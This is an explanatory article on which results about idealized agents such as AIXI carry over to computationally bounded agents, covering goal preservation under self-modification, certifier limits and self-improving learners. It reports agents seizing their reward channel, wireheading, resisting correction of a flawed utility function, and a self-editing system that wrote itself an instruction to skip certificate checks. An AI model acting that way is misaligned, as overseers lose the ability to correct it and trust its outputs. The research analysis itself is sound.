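# Which conclusions about idealized agents hold for agents with limited computation

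## Ideal agents and the limits real agents work under

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an ideal agent is a decision-maker defined by a formula that sets no limit on the computation used to form its beliefs and make its choices. The best-known example is AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect reinforcement learner (a system that learns from numerical rewards), proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, have used such models to argue that a capable agent would protect its goals, take control of its own reward signal and gather power. But nobody can run AIXI, and every agent that exists is a bounded agent, with limited time, memory, data or accuracy of optimization. Whether a conclusion about an ideal agent also holds for a bounded one depends on which limit the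 bounded agent is under and whether the proof relied on the absence of that limit.

The practice of starting from agents that nobody can build comes from theoretical computer science, and chess is the usual example. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because a position does not determine the next move the way one step in arithmetic determines the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching the whole tree of legal moves. No computer could finish that search, and 47 years passed before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. But practical chess programs rest on the concepts of trees and backtracking, as Soares and Fallenstein note in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the same reasoning to alignment. *MIRI's Approach*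 (2015) proposed working on problems that would stay unsolved even with a computer the size of Jupiter, since solving them must require a new concept rather than more hardware. Specifying an agent completely also makes criticism harder to evade. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki page *unbounded analysis*, once Hutter had fully specified AIXI, nobody could reply "I didn't mean that" when critics observed that it would try to seize its reward channel. The page also lists two drawbacks of the method. Nobody can run the code to catch mistakes, and a theorist can simplify away the difficulty at issue. *Announcing AIXI Labs* (2026) gives a more recent reason to study idealized agents. Theorems in textbook reinforcement learning assume, roughly, that an agent can recover from any mistake, so they do not cover catastrophic ones.

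### Histories, policies and value

An agent and its environment interact in cycles. In cycle $t$ the agent sends an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The record of everything before cycle $t$ is the history, $h_{<t}$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for every history. An environment $\nu$ is a rule that gives a distribution over the next observation and reward for every history and action. Both rules take the whole history as input, so nothing in the set-up obliges the world to repeat itself or to forgive errors. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, write the value of a policy as

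$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{s=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{s}\,r_{t+s}\;\Big|\;h_{<t}\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward $s$ cycles away by $\gamma^s$. The factor $1-\gamma$ scales the total so that a constant reward of 1 has value 1. A policy is optimal in $\nu$ if no other policy has a higher value there after any history.

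An agent that does not know its environment can give each candidate environment $\nu$ a positive weight $w_\nu$ and predict with the weighted average, the Bayesian mixture $\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu$. After each cycle, it multiplies each weight by the probability its candidate gave to what happened, then rescales the weights. The Bayes-optimal policy maximizes value under $\xi$, which can differ from value in the true environment.

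Suppose an agent faces a machine with two buttons, A and B, and considers three candidates.

| Candidate | Button A pays | Button B pays | Program length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dud | ½ | 0 | 10 bits | 4/7 |
| Jackpot | ½ | 1 | 11 bits | 2/7 |
| Fuse | ½, until someone presses B | 0, and then neither button ever pays again | 12 bits | 1/7 |

Pressing A forever is worth ½ under all three candidates, and the agent learns nothing from it. Pressing B once, then choosing the best action given the result, is worth $\gamma/2$ with the dud, 1 with the jackpot and 0 with the fuse. The mixture value of trying B is $\tfrac{4}{7}\cdot\tfrac{\gamma}{2}+\tfrac{2}{7} = (2+2\gamma)/7$, which exceeds ½ exactly when $\gamma$ is above ¾, so only a patient agent ever tries B. The agent needs no separate preference for novelty, because its expected reward already includes the value of finding out.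 The fuse is the simplest case of a trap, a state from which the agent can never recover the value it has lost.

### The universal prior and the AIXI formula

The weights in the table come from the program lengths. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to write every hypothesis as a program for one fixed universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program, and to give a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. That is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. The result is the universal prior: every computable hypothesis has some weight, and shorter programs have more. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* obtains AIXI by taking ordinary decision theory, which presupposes that the agent knows the true probabilities, and putting a version of this prior in their place. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the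 simplest form in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that represents a candidate environment, $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, and $U$ is the universal machine that runs it. The condition under the last sum keeps only programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, output exactly the observations and rewards in question. AIXI does all its learning by eliminating programs that contradict the past. The square bracket contains the total reward from the current cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$, since this version uses a fixed lifetime instead of a discount. Each remaining sum averages over the observations and rewards the environment might return, and each max picks the best action. The sums and maxes alternate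 because the agent will have seen the earlier results when it chooses later actions. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best action itself.

For the button machine, the last sum has at most three terms, $2^{-10}$, $2^{-11}$ and $2^{-12}$, in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. Suppose the agent's lifetime is five cycles. If it presses B and receives 1, only the jackpot program remains, and B is the right choice from then on. If it receives 0, the dud and the fuse remain, and A is the better next choice. Working backwards, the expected total reward is 18/7, or about 2.57, for starting with B and 2.5 for starting with A, so the formula selects B. With a lifetime of four cycles, both values are exactly 2, and the formula favors neither button. AIXI does the same calculation over infinitely many programs. It doesn't need to treat chance separately, since a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic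 ones.

Program lengths depend on the choice of $U$. Moving to another universal machine adds at most a constant to each length, the size of an interpreter. Theorists often ignore this constant, but it can change a single decision. If the fuse program were one bit shorter, the value of trying B under discounting would be $(1+\gamma)/4$. This is below ½ for every $\gamma$, so the agent would never press B, however patient it is.

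AIXI is optimal in a similarly narrow sense. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, although others may do better in a particular environment. An impatient agent at a jackpot machine presses A forever and collects half the reward it could have had, but still maximizes expected value under its prior.

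### Five limits

Researchers use "bounded" for several largely unrelated conditions, and a proof may need only one of them to be absent.

No computer, however fast, can compute the universal prior exactly. The weight of a history depends on which programs output it, and no general procedure can distinguish a program that will produce the next observation after a trillion steps from one that will loop forever. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-\ell(q)}$ whenever a program $q$ outputs the history. The running total climbs towards the true weight, but one cannot tell how far it still has to go. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, call a quantity $f(x)$ limit computable if some program $\phi(x,k)$ converges to it as $k$ grows. They liken $\phi$ to an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. That answer will be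 close to the right one if the program has run long enough, but one never knows whether it has. Leike and Hutter want every ideal of a perfect agent to be limit computable, because an ordinary computer cannot approach anything else even in the limit. Solomonoff's predictions meet this standard. Leike and Hutter prove that exact AIXI does not, though a slightly relaxed version does.

Perfect chess is computable in principle. The rule that ends a game after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move makes the game tree finite, so a program for finding the best move exists and would eventually halt. Computers lack the time and memory to run it, so practical programs search part of the tree and estimate the rest. Hutter describes similar ways to approximate AIXI. AIXItl caps the length and running time of the programs it considers, which makes it computable but still hopelessly slow. MC-AIXI-CTW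 samples possible futures and uses a much narrower class of models. It learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a small form of poker without being told the rules. Faster hardware helps with all of these, but it does not make the universal prior computable.

The true environment may also be missing from the hypotheses. If button B on a machine pays 1 at the first press and 0 at the second, the agent is certain after one press that it has the jackpot. The second press contradicts the only hypothesis left, so every weight is zero and Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) identifies a natural environment that is missing even from AIXI's very large hypothesis class, a world that contains another AIXI. The class excludes such a world because computing it would require computing AIXI. Game theorists say that a prior lacks a grain of truth when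 it gives no positive weight to the true environment, including any other agents in it. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of these problems, the agent's beliefs may then oscillate forever, its probabilities may stop matching frequencies, and it may get causes wrong. Even without a grain of truth, a mixture that gives weight $w$ to some predictor never accumulates more than $\log(1/w)$ of extra prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, compared with that predictor. This bound covers only prediction, and the optimality results for AIXI's actions do assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses.

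An agent with the right hypotheses and weights can still choose a suboptimal action if its value estimates are inexact. At $\gamma = 0.9$ trying B is worth about 0.543 and staying with A is worth 0.5, so an agent whose estimates can be off by 0.05 may well stay with A. Its policy is then epsilon-optimal for an epsilon of 0.05, meaning that its expected value is within 0.05 of the best achievable. Theorists settle for epsilon-optimality even when computation time is unlimited, because actions can tie. At $\gamma = ¾$ the two buttons have exactly the same value, and successive approximations will agree to more and more digits without ever establishing that they are equal. Leike and Hutter remark that choosing between tied actions is easy but determining whether a tie exists is hard. However, two policies may be within 0.05 of each other in expected value even though one presses B and the other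 never will, so a theorem about what optimal agents do may fail for agents that are very nearly optimal.

Finally, the policy may come from training and involve no planning. A learning algorithm adjusts a network's parameters on finite data until the network's behaviour scores well, but the resulting policy need not maximize the training reward. If developers train a network on ten thousand duds, it learns to press A. It will probably press A on a jackpot machine too. We cannot tell from the training record whether it compared the two buttons or acquired a habit, because both would have earned the same reward on every dud. *The AIXI perspective on AI safety* (2026) discusses the best-known form of this worry, Alex Turner's objection that reward shapes the behaviour of trained systems but is not what they optimize. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question how far models fine-tuned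 on rewards learn to make decisions implicitly.

### Agents inside their world

AIXI also makes an assumption unrelated to computing power, that the agent is separate from its environment. In the formula, $q$ computes everything except the agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating the player. *Embedded Agency* calls such agents dualistic and contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, an embedded agent, who is part of the world she models and acts on. Emmy is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold an exact model of it. She is made of the same material as everything else, so events can damage or alter her. The world may also contain copies of her, or others who can predict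 what she will do.

Dualism and unlimited computation are separate idealizations, and an agent can have one without the other. MC-AIXI-CTW playing Pacman is bounded but dualistic, because nothing that happens in the maze can affect the program that chooses the moves. Reflective AIXI, which MIRI researchers constructed in 2015, is the reverse case. It relies on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines that may themselves consult the oracle. This lets the agent's hypotheses include worlds that contain its equals, which AIXI's hypotheses cannot. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach to embeddedness, but they say its one serious limitation is that the agent is still computationally unbounded, so nobody knows how it would treat self-improvement.

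Unlimited computation also does not make up for a poor account of embedding. Wyeth and Hutter analysed the most direct repair of AIXI, an agent they call joint AIXI, which uses the universal distribution to predict its own actions along with its observations and rewards. They placed it in a very simple world, where the reward in each cycle equals the action, 0 or 1. For some action sequences, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole run of correct rewards approaches zero as the run grows longer, while the probability that ordinary AIXI assigns never falls below a fixed positive number. These sequences are uncomputable and chosen adversarially for the proof, so joint AIXI might never produce one itself. Wyeth and Hutter also show that rescaling the distribution into a proper probability measure restores learning in every deterministic world, but they leave open whether it does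 so in noisy worlds.

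## How to test whether a result carries over, with self-modification as the worked case

To judge whether a theorem about an ideal agent applies to a bounded agent, we have to find where the proof uses an assumption that the bounded agent does not satisfy. The test has five steps.

1. State the conclusion with its quantifiers. "Optimal agents preserve their goals" could mean that some optimal agent does or that all of them do, for a hundred steps or for ever, after every history or only after histories that the agent's own actions can produce.
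2. Find the step of the proof that breaks without the idealization. It usually needs exact maximization (the agent never takes the slightly worse of two options), a grain of truth, or free computation (thinking takes no time and costs nothing).
3. Replace the idealization with a stated bound, such as epsilon-optimality, a time limit or a maximum error in the agent's beliefs.
4. Redo the proof and follow the error. It may stay constant, grow with time, or change sign, so that the opposite conclusion is true.
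5. Look for a learner that shows the effect. A worst-case bound establishes only that some agent could behave this way. Whether the agents people actually build do so is a matter for experiment.

There are four possible verdicts. A result holds if the same conclusion, with the same quantifiers, is true of every agent within the bound. It holds with a loss if the conclusion is true up to an error that shrinks toward zero as the bound tightens. It fails if, however tight the bound, some agent within it misses the conclusion by a large amount. It reverses if the bound makes the opposite conclusion true. The verdict depends on both the result and the bound. For example, goal preservation, the worked case below, holds with a loss under one bound and fails under another.

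### The best program for a given machine

Not everyone would start from an ideal and weaken it. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed starting from the machine. They argue that perfect rationality is a poor standard because no real program can meet it, and the obstacle is time. They call a function feasible on a given machine if some program returns the answer by the time the agent has to act, which is much stricter than being computable. Under tournament rules, a chess program that searched the whole game tree would lose on the clock before it found its move. Russell and Subramanian therefore change what the maximization ranges over:

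$$f_{\mathrm{opt}}=\arg\max_{f}\,V(f,\mathbf{E}),\qquad l_{\mathrm{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

The perfectly rational agent $f_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is the rule for turning observations into actions that has the highest expected utility $V$ over a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$. The bounded-optimal program $l_{\mathrm{opt}}$ has the highest expected utility among the programs $\mathcal{L}_M$ that the machine $M$ can run, and this utility includes the effects of any delay.

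Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that sorts mail. Suppose it has three procedures for reading an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after six seconds, the best program runs only the five-second procedure. They prove more generally that when the deadline is known, the best program is the single procedure of highest quality that finishes in time. This result compares only programs the machine can run, so there is no need to calculate how far the best one falls short of a perfect reader.

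Restricting the programs can also reverse a conclusion. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If two unbounded players know how many rounds they will play, the only equilibrium is for both to defect in every round. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that if each player is instead a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, an almost fully cooperative equilibrium exists as long as that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

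Bounded optimality is defined relative to a machine and a distribution of environments, and the best program can change with either. Russell and Subramanian could find the best program for a mail sorter with a fixed set of procedures, but they did not try to identify the best chess program for a computer with eight megabytes of memory. Training a network on some hardware does not produce the best program for that hardware either. Bounded optimality is therefore also an ideal for a trained policy, and a theorem about bounded-optimal programs needs the same test as a theorem about AIXI. Russell and Subramanian's objection to the usual approach still has some merit. They suspect, but admit they cannot prove, that designs that approximate perfect rationality are poor starting points for good bounded programs.

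### What a perfect maximizer does with the power to rewrite itself

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system still pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this argument. In its model, every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world and the name of the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that names its present policy leaves itself unchanged. A utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up the scores, discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. The total is not rescaled, so the most an agent can obtain is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

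Whether a self-modifying agent keeps its goals depends on how it evaluates changes to itself. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers that a certain command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. An agent they call hedonistic judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, so it issues the command at once and loses interest in chess. A second agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions. It is indifferent to the command because it expects the command to change nothing, and it may damage itself by accident. An agent they call realistic also judges the future by its present utility function, but it correctly predicts that a modified successor would play worse chess, so it leaves the bug alone.

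Their theorem concerns realistic agents. Let $Q_1(h,a)$ be the expected discounted utility, by the original utility function, of taking action $a$ after history $h$ and leaving the rest to whichever policies come next. If the original policy $\pi_1$ is optimal, then at every step $t$ and for every sequence of observations

$$Q_1\big(h_{<t},\pi_t(h_{<t})\big)=Q_1\big(h_{<t},\pi_1(h_{<t})\big)$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy in charge at step $t$. However often the agent has rewritten itself, its current choice is worth exactly as much as the choice its original policy would have made.

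Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an optimal agent never modifies itself, assuming that it changes its policy only for a strict gain, never on a tie. In effect, this shows that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues drop the assumption and cover every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. As they observe, Hibbard's weaker result holds even for agents that do not foresee the effects of modifying themselves, so it could not have identified what keeps an agent safe. Their own theorem covers only histories that the agent's choices can produce, so a successor may still have terrible plans for situations that will never arise.

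The proof is by induction on the time step. Suppose the policy in charge at step $t$ chooses optimally by the original utility function, and one of its options is to install a successor that would act suboptimally after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so installing this successor has strictly lower expected utility than reinstalling the original policy. An exact maximizer never takes an option with strictly lower expected utility, so the next policy is also optimal.

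The words "strictly lower" depend on exact maximization. The proof doesn't need the grain of truth, because it measures value by the agent's own beliefs, right or wrong. The result also depends, less visibly, on free computation. Under the theorem, being able to modify itself neither helps nor harms an ideal agent, but a bounded agent could gain by rewriting itself to run faster, so it has a reason to self-modify that the ideal agent lacks. The theorem also assumes that neither the utility function nor the environment's responses depend on the modifications themselves, and these two assumptions are separate from any limit on computation. The theorem doesn't rule out wireheading, since an agent that never alters its utility function might still alter the chess program that reports who has won. The ideal agent also keeps its original utility function whether or not that function was a good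 one, and if the designers made a mistake in it, Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist the correction.

### Replacing exact maximization with a bound

One might expect a nearly perfect maximizer to keep nearly all of its value. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the model and let the agent fall short of the best achievable value by up to $\epsilon$. They prove that the policy in charge at step $t$ may, in expectation, be worse than the original policy by as much as

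$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

If the policy used at step $t$ will lose an amount $\delta$ from then on, discounting reduces that loss to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ when measured from step 1. The agent is within $\epsilon$ of optimal at step 1, so $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ is at most $\epsilon$, and $\delta$ is at most $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. The other term in the bound limits the loss to the total available, because no policy can lose more than that.

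With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the possible loss starts at 0.01 and grows tenfold about every 229 steps, reaching its ceiling of 100 after about 917 steps. Better optimization delays this only slightly, since making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller adds about 229 steps. Heavier discounting speeds it up, and with $\gamma=0.9$ and the same $\epsilon$, all value may be lost after about 66 steps.

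A perfect maximizer discounts the future just as steeply, but it accepts no loss, however small. An epsilon-optimizer can ignore losses below a threshold, and discounting shrinks even the loss of the entire distant future below it. That loss is still full size when the distant future arrives. An agent that cared only about discounted value as seen from step 1 would have no reason for regret, since it loses at most 0.01 by that measure. But Tětek and colleagues consider the result serious because designers often discount when planning far ahead takes too much computation, and they still care what the system does at its thousandth step.

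They also construct agents that come within a factor of $\gamma$ of the bound. Action 1 earns 1 and action 0 earns 0. Policy $i$ chooses action 1 if $i$ is at most 917 and action 0 otherwise, and it always installs policy $i+1$ as its successor. The agent starts with policy 1, so it earns 1 on each of the first 917 steps and 0 on every step after that. Discounted to step 1, the lost reward is $100\times0.99^{917}$, just under 0.01, so the agent is within its permitted error.

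A fixed policy that chose action 1 for 917 steps and action 0 afterwards would lose as much as the self-modifying agent, but a stricter requirement distinguishes the two. If the agent must be within 0.01 of optimal after every history, not only at the start, the fixed policy is excluded. The chain of policies is not, because policy 1 begins a new run of 917 good steps whenever it is put in charge, whatever the history. But the guarantee applies only to policy 1, which the agent has already replaced by step 918.

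The bound is also an average over what the agent might observe. Suppose the first observation is a rare signal with probability 1 in 10,000, and the agent installs a successor that acts as badly as possible after that signal and perfectly otherwise. The expected loss is about 0.0099, which is within the permitted error, but if the signal appears, the agent loses everything from its second step on.

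### Wrong goals and wrong beliefs

Tětek and colleagues next consider an agent that maximizes exactly but has imperfect knowledge, with a utility function that is off by up to $\epsilon$ at every step. Its loss is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 for the same numbers, and does not grow. The loss can reach this bound. Suppose action 1 is worth 1 and action 0 is worth 0.98, but the agent's utility function assigns 0.99 to both. The agent may then choose action 0 forever and lose 0.02 at each step.

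For beliefs, suppose the probability the agent gives to any event at the next step is off by up to $\epsilon$. The bound is

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$$

or about 99.5 out of 100, from the first step onwards. An error of one percentage point per step is a large error over a horizon of a hundred steps, because the mistakes compound in the prediction. In their example utility stays at 1 until the first bad observation and is 0 ever after. One action is perfectly safe and the other carries a 2 percent risk each time, but the agent believes that both carry a risk of 1 percent. If it always takes the risky action, it loses about two thirds of what it could have had. The proof establishes the true worst case only to within a factor of 2, so 99.5 may overstate it.

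| Error of 0.01 in | Step 1 | Step 459 | Step 918 and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximization | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Utility function | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Beliefs | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

Errors of knowledge do not grow over successive self-modifications, because an agent that has them is still an exact maximizer under its mistaken utility function and beliefs. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues therefore applies to it without change. Each successor is exactly as good as the original by that mistaken standard, so the only loss comes from the gap between that standard and the true one. If the agent's estimate of every policy's value is within some amount of the truth, the policy that looks best to it falls short of the true best by at most twice that amount.

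Goal preservation holds with a loss when the bound is on knowledge, since both losses shrink to zero as $\epsilon$ does. When the bound is on maximization and the agent's life has no end, it fails, because for any $\epsilon$ above zero the possible loss eventually reaches the ceiling. For a life of fixed length it again holds with a loss; at step 100, the agent can have lost at most about 0.027. A verdict of "fails" does not measure danger, since for more than the first 850 steps the agent with slightly wrong beliefs has a larger worst-case loss than the agent that maximizes imperfectly.

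### How much a worst case establishes

The theorem of Tětek and colleagues shows that someone who knows only that an agent is within 0.01 of optimal cannot infer that its thousandth version will be any good. They say explicitly that it does not predict collapse in every epsilon-optimizer. For the collapse to happen, the agent must choose, from all the successors that look nearly as good as the best, the one that will go wrong later, and nothing in the theorem makes this choice likely. The theorem also assumes that the agent can rewrite any part of itself at any moment and that nobody corrects it.

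Random errors might do less harm than adversarial ones, and the paper compares the two for errors of knowledge. In its example, the agent loses 0.5 if each error in its utility function is randomly up or down, compared with 2 in the worst case. For errors in belief, the loss is about 11 with random errors and 99.5 in the worst case. The losses from random errors are still far from negligible. The paper leaves the corresponding calculation for inexact maximization to later work, but suggests that many realistic models would show the same exponential pattern. It also expresses doubt that the agent could protect itself by learning how large its own errors are, because it would make errors of the same size in reasoning about them.

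The last step of the test is to look for a learner that behaves this way. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems built on language models that edit their own prompts, tools, code or training procedures. Some have improved a good deal. The coding agent SICA went from solving 17 percent of a set of software tasks to 53 percent at its peak, across 15 edits to its own code. But a bad edit can persist. In an experiment by Roesner and Kohno, a self-editing system encountered benchmark tasks with faulty security certificates and wrote itself an instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions kept the instruction and produced insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

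This is evidence that a harmful modification can persist after its cause is gone, but the experiments are too short to show whether losses grow exponentially. The longest run among the representative studies that Pu and colleagues compare had 100 search iterations. With the numbers used above, even the worst possible agent would have lost almost nothing by step 100. Pu and colleagues treat it as an open question whether goals survive long sequences of updates.

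### A limit that makes certification possible

An agent that cannot trust its own judgement of a successor might rely on an automatic check, such as a test suite or a second model acting as reviewer. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether any such check can be fully reliable. They score a program 1 if it halts on a fixed input and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A certifier receives the current program and a proposed replacement, and must always halt with a verdict. They prove that no certifier accepts every improvement and rejects everything else.

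The proof builds a replacement program that the certifier must misjudge. Suppose the current program scores 0. The replacement obtains its own source code, which a classical theorem of Stephen Kleene permits, and runs the certifier on itself. If the certifier accepts, the replacement outputs 0, which is no improvement. If the certifier rejects, the replacement outputs 1, which is an improvement, so the certifier is wrong in both cases. Moser and colleagues extend the argument to a searcher, which need only return one improvement whenever a stream of proposals contains one, and to certifiers that use random numbers and may err a third of the time. A check that accepts only replacements with a proof of improvement avoids false approvals. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after finding such a proof, works this way. But every check of this kind misses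 infinitely many real improvements, and Löb's theorem makes it hard for an agent to prove that its successor's reasoning is trustworthy.

The impossibility result has the same form as the earlier ones, so the same test applies. For every certifier there is a replacement that defeats it, and the critical step in the proof is that the replacement can run the whole certifier and still have time to answer. Suppose instead that an answer counts only if it arrives within $T$ steps, and that the searcher considers a fixed number of proposals, with a limit on the time for producing each. The impossibility then no longer holds, because a simple perfect searcher exists. It runs every proposal for $T$ steps and returns the first that beats the current program. A proposal that tried to run this searcher inside itself would need more than $T$ steps, miss the deadline and score 0.

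But the reversal applies only to the timed score. Moser and colleagues show how far the timed score can depart from the true one. With ten tasks, their construction starts with a program that solves all ten, but always just after the deadline, so its true score is 10 and its timed score is 0. The second program answers one task immediately, gives up on another and solves the remaining eight late, for a true score of 9 and a timed score of 1. Each later program makes the same trade. After five updates the timed score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5, and a perfect searcher for the timed score has approved every step. The decline involves no deception by any program. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would expose the lost answers.

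Working systems show a similar pattern, though the cause differs somewhat. Pu and colleagues cite a study in which a model's reviews of code became more favourable while the code got worse. In another, an evaluator evolved together with the skills it judged. Once the experimenters removed the evaluator's fixed reference points, one of its measures passed almost every report. In these systems the reviewer misjudged the work or became more lenient, whereas in the ten-task construction the check is correct and never changes, but misses damage that lies beyond its time limit. A longer time limit would not help with a lenient reviewer, but a fixed reference outside the system's control might.

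### Capacity and the limit on data

Even an accurate test covers a finite number of examples, and a self-modifying learner can become flexible enough to fit any labels on them. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider a learner that may enlarge the set of predictors it chooses from. They measure the size of such a set by its VC dimension, the largest number of points to which its members can assign yes-or-no labels in every possible combination. For predictors given by the sign of a polynomial in one variable, this number is one more than the highest degree allowed. With 20 data points and polynomials of degree up to 19, the learner can match any labels, even ones set by coin tosses, so a perfect match is no evidence that it has learned anything. Yet a learner that raises the degree whenever this improves its fit has a good reason for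 each increase.

Wang and colleagues ask when a self-modifying learner keeps the standard guarantee that some number of random examples, fixed in advance, is enough to find a predictor close to the best available, whatever process generates the data. The guarantee holds if and only if the set of all predictors the learner could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension at each stage is not enough, because a set with a single predictor has dimension zero, yet a learner that moves through enough such sets can reach a collection whose dimension is infinite.

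Wang and colleagues require a single bound that covers every environment. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis and its prediction error is bounded, but the bound, $\log(1/w)$, is larger for more complex environments. No single number covers them all, so AIXI is not a counterexample.

They also propose a rule that keeps a learner within the limit. Under this rule, the learner accepts a modification only if the new predictor does better on separate validation data by a set margin, after an allowance for sampling error, and the new set of predictors stays within a limited-capacity family that the designers chose beforehand. With high probability, every accepted change reduces the true error by at least the margin. If the error starts at 30 percent, the best predictor in the family has an error of 10 percent and the margin is 2 points, the learner can accept at most ten changes.

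These results assume that the examples are drawn independently from one unchanging source, which is rarely true for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. They also concern guarantees, not typical performance. Large neural networks often predict well with far more capacity than such theorems allow, so a learner that exceeds the limit may still learn, but without a general guarantee. Finally, the acceptance rule works only while it stays in force, and a learner that can edit the rule may gain, by its own measure of utility, from loosening it. Wang and colleagues therefore require that the rule be fixed, enforced from outside, or subject to a further rule of the same kind. The last option leads to a regress, which they do not claim to have solved.

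## Optimality guarantees, from AIXI to programs that can run

An agent whose actions affect what it observes can predict everything it sees and still miss most of the available reward. AIXI has strong theoretical guarantees for prediction, but its guarantees for reward are weak or relative to its prior, even with unlimited computation.

### What AIXI is optimal for

AIXI maximizes

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

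This is the value of a policy $\pi$ at the start of the agent's life, averaged over all computable environments with the weights of the universal prior. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this average in 2007 as a measure of intelligence. AIXI is defined to maximize it, so no policy can score higher. Any policy that beats AIXI in some environments therefore loses at least as much in others, when each difference is multiplied by the environment's weight. Hutter derived this in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* in 2002 and named it balanced Pareto optimality. For example, at $\gamma=0.9$, the best policy for the three button machines tries B once. An agent that presses A forever earns 0.05 more with the dud and 0.5 more with the fuse, but 0.5 less with the jackpot. After weighting, it gains 0.1 and loses 0.143.

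Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy has at least the same value in every environment and a higher value in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average value than AIXI, which is impossible because AIXI maximizes that average. In a small class of environments, Pareto optimality excludes some policies. Among the three button machines, for example, pressing B forever is not Pareto optimal, because pressing B once and then choosing the best action earns the same with the jackpot and the fuse and more with the dud.

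Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the condition excludes no policy. For any policy and any rival, some environment produces the same observations until their actions first differ, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent took the policy's action and 0 forever if it took the rival's. The environment has to store only a finite history and one action, so it is computable even if the policy is not. To keep the policy of always pressing B from being dominated, we add a machine that gives reward 0 in the first cycle, then 1 forever if the agent presses B again and 0 forever if it switches to A.

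A more demanding standard compares the agent with one that knows the environment from the start. A policy is self-optimizing for a class if its average reward per cycle approaches the best possible in every environment of the class as its lifetime grows. Hutter proved that if any policy at all is self-optimizing for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy is too. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy known to do well, and let $V^*_\nu$ be the best achievable value in $\nu$. Then

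$$V^*_\nu-V^{\pi_\xi}_\nu\;\le\;\frac{1}{w_\nu}\sum_{\rho}w_\rho\big(V^*_\rho-V^{\tilde\pi}_\rho\big)$$

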